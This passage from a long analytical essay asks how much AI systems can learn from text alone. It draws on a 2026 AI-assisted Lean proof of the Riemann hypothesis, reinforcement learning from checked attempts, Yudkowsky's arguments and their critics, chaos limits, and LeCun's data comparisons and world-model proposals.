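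Rubinstein's check of the final proof covered 1,484,729 declarations, and the checker accepted them all. This doesn't show that the model rarely makes mistakes, because Lean also reports errors while someone is writing a proof, so a model can try again until each step passes. But Lean can't indicate which valid steps are worth taking. If a proof needed ten important choices with 20 plausible options each, there would be about ten trillion combinations, and a model would never finish unless it judged well which ideas were promising.

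On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Much of the original was therefore unnecessary, and its length doesn't show that the proof is a pile of special cases with no unifying principle, like the local rules in the Othello model. Alpöge was responsible for some of the excess. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said he had padded the written document as a joke, and that it was really about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 he had announced.

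Some critics think the proof lacks what matters most. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". These are reasonable complaints about what people have gained, but they don't show that the model didn't understand the mathematics, just as an audience's confusion doesn't show that the lecturer was confused.

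### Why mathematics is a special case

Mathematics suits a system that learns from symbols about as well as any subject could. A prime number is a whole number above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Someone who knows this definition, and what whole numbers are, isn't missing anything about primes that sensory experience could teach them. Chalmers's imaginary thinker without senses could do arithmetic for the same reason. Written definitions of red or pain, by contrast, leave out much of what people learn from seeing red or feeling pain.

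In principle, the text even contained enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because textbooks state the standard axioms of mathematics and the theorem follows from them. Only the work of finding the proof was missing. But no amount of similar work on existing books would reveal the height of a particular tree that nobody had measured.

Mathematicians can also check an answer without already knowing it, and Lean lets them do this automatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A program can test a proof or a piece of code, but it can't so easily test whether a nurse has reassured a frightened patient.

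### Learning from checked attempts

Automatic checking matters because it makes reinforcement learning possible on a large scale. In a simplified version, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm then adjusts the weights by

(reward − average reward) × (the adjustment that makes this attempt more likely)

Suppose two of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.125, so the first factor is 0.875 for each success and −0.125 for each failure. The model becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. The checker supplied the information that those steps work, which perhaps no one had ever written down. Each check supplies only about half a bit of information at this success rate, but developers can run a huge number of checks.

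The clearest demonstration came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any text, using only the rules and games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Language models usually can't start from nothing like this. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the first factor is zero and the model learns nothing. It must already have learned enough from text to succeed sometimes.

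Researchers dispute how much the later training adds. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's score on the AIME, the school mathematics contest, from about 16% to 71%. Later that year, Yue and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, the base models had learned more from text than their first answers suggested.

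Those models were much weaker than the ones behind the 2026 proofs, so the finding may not apply to the latter. The proofs are strong evidence that a trained system can have a deep grasp of mathematical structure. Because the training was mixed, the proofs don't show how much of that grasp came from text.

### Hurricanes

The best AI weather forecasters learn by prediction, as language models do, but from different data. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The US National Hurricane Center considers the model one of its best tools.

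Models of this kind take the temperature, wind and pressure at points around the globe and predict the values some hours later. They then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained its experimental cyclone model on a reconstruction of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones.

Writing about hurricanes would be a poor substitute for weather records. Books explain that warm water feeds a storm, but they don't give the wind at thousands of points every few hours. The records are lists of numbers that people had no reason to put into prose.

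The training data combine measurements with the output of a physics simulation, which meteorologists use to fill the gaps between instruments, so equations that people had already written down helped to produce the data. Good forecasts do not show that a model has learned those equations, since the transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned Newton's law.

### Robots

For physical work, developers have combined text and images with recordings of movement. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which started as a model trained on text and images from the web. Its developers trained it further on recordings that 13 robots collected over 17 months, mostly in an office kitchen. In situations that the recordings didn't cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

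The web data helped RT-2 recognise unfamiliar objects and follow unfamiliar instructions, but its developers reported that the data had not given the robot any movements beyond the kinds in the robot recordings. This is close to what Browning and LeCun would have predicted.

In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms, though not always at the first attempt. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. The model did better in new homes as the number of homes in its training data increased, much as the taxi model learned more from varied routes.

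Both systems are old by the standards of the field, so their success rates are a poor guide to what robots can do now. Their training is more informative because it resembles Michael's version of the octopus story, in which a few examples on land complete what the octopus learned from the cable. The robots needed the equivalent examples for housework, and those examples were expensive.

### Uneven abilities

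In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Melanie Mitchell warned against judging AI systems by their best results. People who are good at one thing are usually good at similar things, so someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can be trusted with a primary school worksheet. Mitchell argues that AI systems can solve the advanced problems and fail at the worksheet, or answer a question in one wording and not in another. Mitchell concludes from this unevenness that whatever models of the world these systems have "are not like ours". The essay links the difference to the way people learn, as curious creatures with bodies who seek out information and care what happens.

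Several of Mitchell's warnings apply much less to the November proofs than to exams. One is that a model may have seen the test questions in training, as GPT-4 seems to have done with programming problems published before 2021. An open problem has no known answer to leak. Another is that a system may be right for the wrong reason, which is unlikely with a formal proof. An image classifier in a 2018 study, by contrast, was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones.

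Mitchell's examples are also dated. The programming result concerns GPT-4, and the skin classifier wasn't a language model. The essay's main example from school mathematics is the problem about undersized kiwis, but the leading models of May 2026 answered nearly all the questions correctly in an informal test of similar trick problems. Mitchell doesn't say which models wrote summaries of books that don't exist.

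Language models' abilities are still uneven, though most of the particular failures that people have used to illustrate this have gone away. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had trouble with reversed questions, and GPT-5.2 did worse on a contest for young children than on the AIME.

The successes are also a selected sample. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given for the October release. Few mathematicians solve a tenth of the famous problems they try, so this rate isn't in itself a weakness. But anyone who saw only the solved problems would overestimate how reliably the system solves such problems.

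The record therefore supports Mitchell's claim that these systems differ from people. It gives less support to the inference that understanding unlike ours is shallow. A system with many separate mechanisms, as Queloz and Beckmann describe, could understand number theory deeply but playground puzzles poorly.

Mitchell's explanation of the difference also fits the record only partly. The essay contrasts people, who actively seek information, with "passive predictors of next tokens", a phrase that describes base models better than the systems that produced these results. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes an earlier result about prime numbers, from August, for which Claude tried about 650 ideas that failed. Alpöge supplied much of the direction in November, and had cared about the problem since childhood. But *A claimed proof of the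 Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which summarizes Quanta's reporting, states that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In those cases people chose the problem, then left the system to work on it.

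## Arguments about how much a more capable intelligence could learn from text

Future systems will probably be more capable than the ones that produced the November proofs, and they may learn more from the same books. How much more depends on why today's models fall short. Greater intelligence helps if they fail to extract something that the text contains, but not if the text doesn't contain it.

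### Twenty houses

Suppose a street has 20 houses, each either red or blue, and the only surviving records compare neighbours. House 1 is the same colour as house 2, house 2 differs from house 3, and so on up to house 20. Without the records, the houses could be coloured in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Each of the 19 comparisons halves the number of possibilities, which leaves two.

Telling whether house 4 matches house 17 requires linking 13 comparisons, which a better reader would manage but a poor reader might not, even if they remembered every comparison.

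But even the best possible reader would still have two candidate streets, A and B, which are the same except that every red house in one is blue in the other. Both would have produced exactly the same records, so

odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × P(records if A) ÷ P(records if B) = odds of A before reading.

No amount of thought changes those odds, though anyone who saw one house could then work out the colours of all 20. Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling on working out what a speaker meant is a limit of this second kind, so it holds for a model of any size.

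It is often hard to tell which limit applies to a real text until somebody overcomes it. Before November, nobody knew for certain whether the standard axioms of mathematics could settle the Riemann hypothesis.

### The alien message

The best-known argument for a very high limit on how much an intelligence could learn from data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In the story, the average person is about as clever as a gifted person today. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes bits. After about seven weeks, people have received about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. They notice that neighbouring groups of bits are similar, that the message nearly repeats every 512 groups, and eventually that it could be a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

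Ten years later a second picture arrives, which is consistent with those objects having moved slightly. Physicists write equations for the movements and have to revise them heavily after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. By the time the aliens finally teach them the word for "rock", people have worked out much of the aliens' physics and begun to guess at their psychology. The people in the story stand for a fast AI, and the slow aliens for its makers.

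Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. In the story's most disputed passage, he writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that there are limits. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit unrelated to a fact provides no information about it. But he argues that people come nowhere close to these limits. The story illustrates this view but is not evidence for it, since its author decided what the readers would discover.

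The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the webcam frames fit too many theories. An apple that speeds up as it falls could be in a spaceship with its engines on, or the ground might simply attract everything equally. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to suppose that there was an object out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about

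*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the gravity of another small object pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with very heavy balls and shield it from the air. titotal illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

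Part of the dispute is about what it means to have a hypothesis. A mind that could list every short theory would have general relativity on its list before it saw any frames of a falling apple. The frames matter only if they make that theory more likely than its rivals, and titotal is right that three frames would hardly do so.

A text-only reader is much better off than the AI with the webcam, because other people have already designed the experiments and recorded what happened. Libraries contain Cavendish's results, centuries of observations of Mercury, and measurements of starlight bending near the sun. Someone who had read all this without meeting the theory of relativity would have good reason to look for such a theory.

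### Predicting text and writing it

A common argument is that a model trained to predict human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky replied that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them, but a reader who has seen only "8051" has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Multiplying is still easy when the primes are hundreds of digits long, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. Similarly, a scientist reports how an experiment turned out, while a predictor has to work out the result in advance. People also make mistakes without trying to, but predicting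 those mistakes requires knowing something about how they think.

The argument shows that next-token prediction does not inherently limit a model to human ability, since a model could still improve its predictions by becoming more capable than any human author. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against treating the smartest authors as an upper limit.

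Some people go further and argue that predicting text well enough would eventually require an intelligence far beyond ours. Much of what people write down is measurement, such as tide tables, hospital records and telescope logs. On this view, a perfect predictor of this text would need to capture whatever produced the numbers, so it would have to know a great deal about tides, diseases and stars.

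However, Yudkowsky's examples mix limits on computation with limits on information. The prime factors of 8051 can be computed from the number alone, but the result of a new experiment may depend on facts that nobody has recorded. For example, a perfect reader of everything written before 2010 might predict that someone would find new bacteria, but could not describe in detail a particular bacterium discovered in 2020.

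A perfect predictor would also be uncertain much of the time. If a diarist tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the best prediction is 0.5 for each side, and the average penalty cannot fall below −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Perfect prediction of text means giving every continuation the right probability, which does not require certainty about which one comes next. A perfect predictor would give each arrangement of the street's red and blue houses a probability of one half.

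### What training actually rewards

Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that this compares a perfect score on one task with ordinary performance on another. People also predict what they are about to see, and nobody does that perfectly. The difficulty of a perfect score is weak evidence of how far a particular system will get.

Training may stop far short of perfection because some knowledge hardly affects the score. Suppose that understanding a certain rule would reduce a model's penalty from 5 to 1, but only on one token in a billion. The average penalty would fall by

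(5 − 1) / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000000004.

Training that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average prediction error is unlikely to find a rule that barely lowers that error, even if the rule is in the text and would be useful elsewhere. Models that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law show that the gap between predicting well and learning the underlying rule can be large in practice. A more capable learner, or a different training method, might close it.

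One commenter noted that developers already train models in other ways, so the limits of pure text prediction matter little in practice. That is a fair description of current products, but those limits still matter for the claim about what text can teach.

### Chaos and missing measurements

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some tasks have low ceilings for any intelligence. Their main example is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days

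error = initial error × 2^(*t*/*d*).

If errors in a weather forecast double every day and the forecast becomes useless once they are about 1,000 times their original size, the forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would add only ten more. According to Heninger and Johnson, real weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments can extend that limit, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

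A superintelligence might still do well at some related tasks, such as predicting how often storms occur, even if it couldn't give the date of a particular storm. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, though they acknowledge that it is still unknown how much chaos affects the brain as a whole.

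The limits on prediction are a good argument against omniscience but a poor one against deep understanding. A meteorologist who can explain why nobody can forecast rain a month ahead understands the weather better than someone who tries to forecast it. The same limits apply to a system with cameras and thermometers, so they aren't specific to learning from text.

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues more generally that discovery depends more on data than on intelligence. On this account, people seem much cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they copy what earlier generations learned by trial and error. Arctic explorers of normal intelligence starved where the Inuit lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to hunt the local animals or build igloos. Physicists once made discoveries with equipment in their back gardens but now need experiments that cost billions. The essay asks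 whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players in days, but the essay points out that it could generate its own data by playing against itself. Systems that check their own proofs can do this too. In medicine or archaeology, more reasoning cannot supply new observations of patients or ruins.

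The argument explains why a brilliant mind with no data would achieve nothing. It is a weaker argument against learning from text, because if human abilities rest mostly on accumulated culture, a library contains much of what made people capable. People may also have missed more in the data they already had than the argument implies. For example, the proofs of 2026 used mathematics that had been in print for years.

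### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun argues that text contains too little data, as well as the wrong kind. He made the comparison with a child in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large model trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second:

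16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is about 58 times as much as the text. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks down the figure of 20 megabytes a second as two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and ten bytes a second per fibre.

LeCun's figures have since changed. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version with 10¹⁴ bytes of text and an optic nerve that carries about one megabyte a second. He used similar totals in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

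| | 2024 interview | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Visual signal per second | 20 megabytes | 1 megabyte |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Total seen by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total ÷ text | 58 | 0.58 |

By the revised figures, the model has received more data than the child, though LeCun rounds both totals to the same number. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. That conclusion now has to depend on what the data contain, because the amount of data no longer supports it.

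Counting bytes is a doubtful way to measure how much can be learned, because video is highly redundant. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what they saw a moment earlier. Someone who watches a film in high definition instead of low resolution receives many times more data but learns almost nothing more about the plot. Lex Fridman raised a related objection when talking to LeCun, saying that language is already compressed.

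LeCun replied that the world is much richer than language can express. He also regards redundancy as an advantage, since a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to predict. He has a point, because pure static has no redundancy and would teach nothing, even though it would contain the most information per byte. But redundancy alone isn't enough, since a system would learn nothing from a video of a blank wall. A video is useful when it shows many different events that follow the same rules, which can't be measured by counting bytes.

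People blind from birth are another problem for the comparison. They receive none of the visual data on which LeCun's calculation depends, yet they are not less intelligent as a result. They can still learn from their other senses, but their case shows that a child doesn't need that enormous stream of visual data to become intelligent.

Comparing word counts gives better evidence for the weak claim that text is an inefficient way to learn. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. At three words for every four tokens, LeCun's 10¹³ tokens contain about 125,000 times as many words. Children may need fewer words because they can also see and handle things, or because the brain learns more efficiently from the same data, but the comparison can't separate these explanations. Andrew Ng, in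 *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, concludes more optimistically that a huge quantity of text partly makes up for the lack of other experience.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They argued that developers were running out of high-quality human data in subjects such as mathematics and science, and that this data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. The systems they proposed would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate, and not only from people's opinions of an answer.

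Silver and Sutton's main example of progress was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker. The generated proofs support their case, but in mathematics a computer can check an attempt quickly. It might take months to learn whether an AI health adviser's advice had worked, and that would be only one result from one person.

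### LeCun's world models

As a remedy, LeCun proposes a system that learns to predict the effects of its actions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system with such a model could simulate actions and choose a sequence that leads to its goal.

LeCun thinks it is a mistake to try to predict every detail. If a camera turns to show the rest of a room, no system can predict the pattern of the carpet. Physicists face the same problem with a gas, so they predict its pressure and temperature and ignore where each molecule is. LeCun wants AI systems to find useful summaries of this kind for themselves.

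His method is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder *E*, turns an observation *x* into a shorter description. Another, the predictor *P*, takes the description at time *t* and an action *a*, and training reduces the difference between

*P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) and *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁).

The system predicts the next description, not the next image. The encoder could easily make every prediction correct by describing every image as zero, but the predictions would then be useless, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

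LeCun also wants systems to experiment. Babies at around eight months repeatedly drop toys from their high chairs and watch them fall. He suggests that an AI system could similarly choose actions whose results it is unsure of and correct its model when it is wrong. He accepts that action isn't always necessary, since astronomers learned to predict the planets' movements without being able to move them.

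There are few public results so far. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but in June it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also describes two papers from his research circle in late May. One gives a formal proof about JEPA, and the other finds that current world models are brittle. In July, LeCun said that AMI's video models could already detect physically impossible events on screen. In September, a company vice-president said that AMI was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun told an audience at Brown University that within five years, researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI.

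Other companies still try to predict the images themselves. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates up to a minute of video from one or more pictures while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. If systems like this keep improving, LeCun's case against generating every detail will look weaker, although a convincing video doesn't show that a model could plan a real task.

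### A reader who can ask questions

A text-trained system that can question people or use instruments doesn't have to rely on what people happened to write down. In the street of 20 houses, it could ask a resident the colour of one front door. People often supply missing facts when asked, as Kamath and colleagues' caption writers did. Instruments can supply facts that nobody knows, such as the height of an unmeasured tree.

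A system that can request measurements may still receive the results as text. A thermometer reading is a string of digits, the same kind of input as an old weather diary. But unlike a system that only reads the diary, one that requests readings can choose what to measure and when, so it can look for an observation that would distinguish between two theories.

A more intelligent reasoner can learn the same thing from fewer experiments by choosing them better. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500,000 experiments on average. Halving the remaining explanations with each experiment would take about 20. No intelligence could reliably do it in fewer, given Yudkowsky's own limit on how much one bit can provide.

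Text would leave some gaps. Learning to surf would still require a body and practice, and measurements of light might never convey what red looks like. Chaos would still limit long-range forecasts. Experiments also take time, and a study of how a drug given to 40-year-olds affects their health at 70 would take 30 years.
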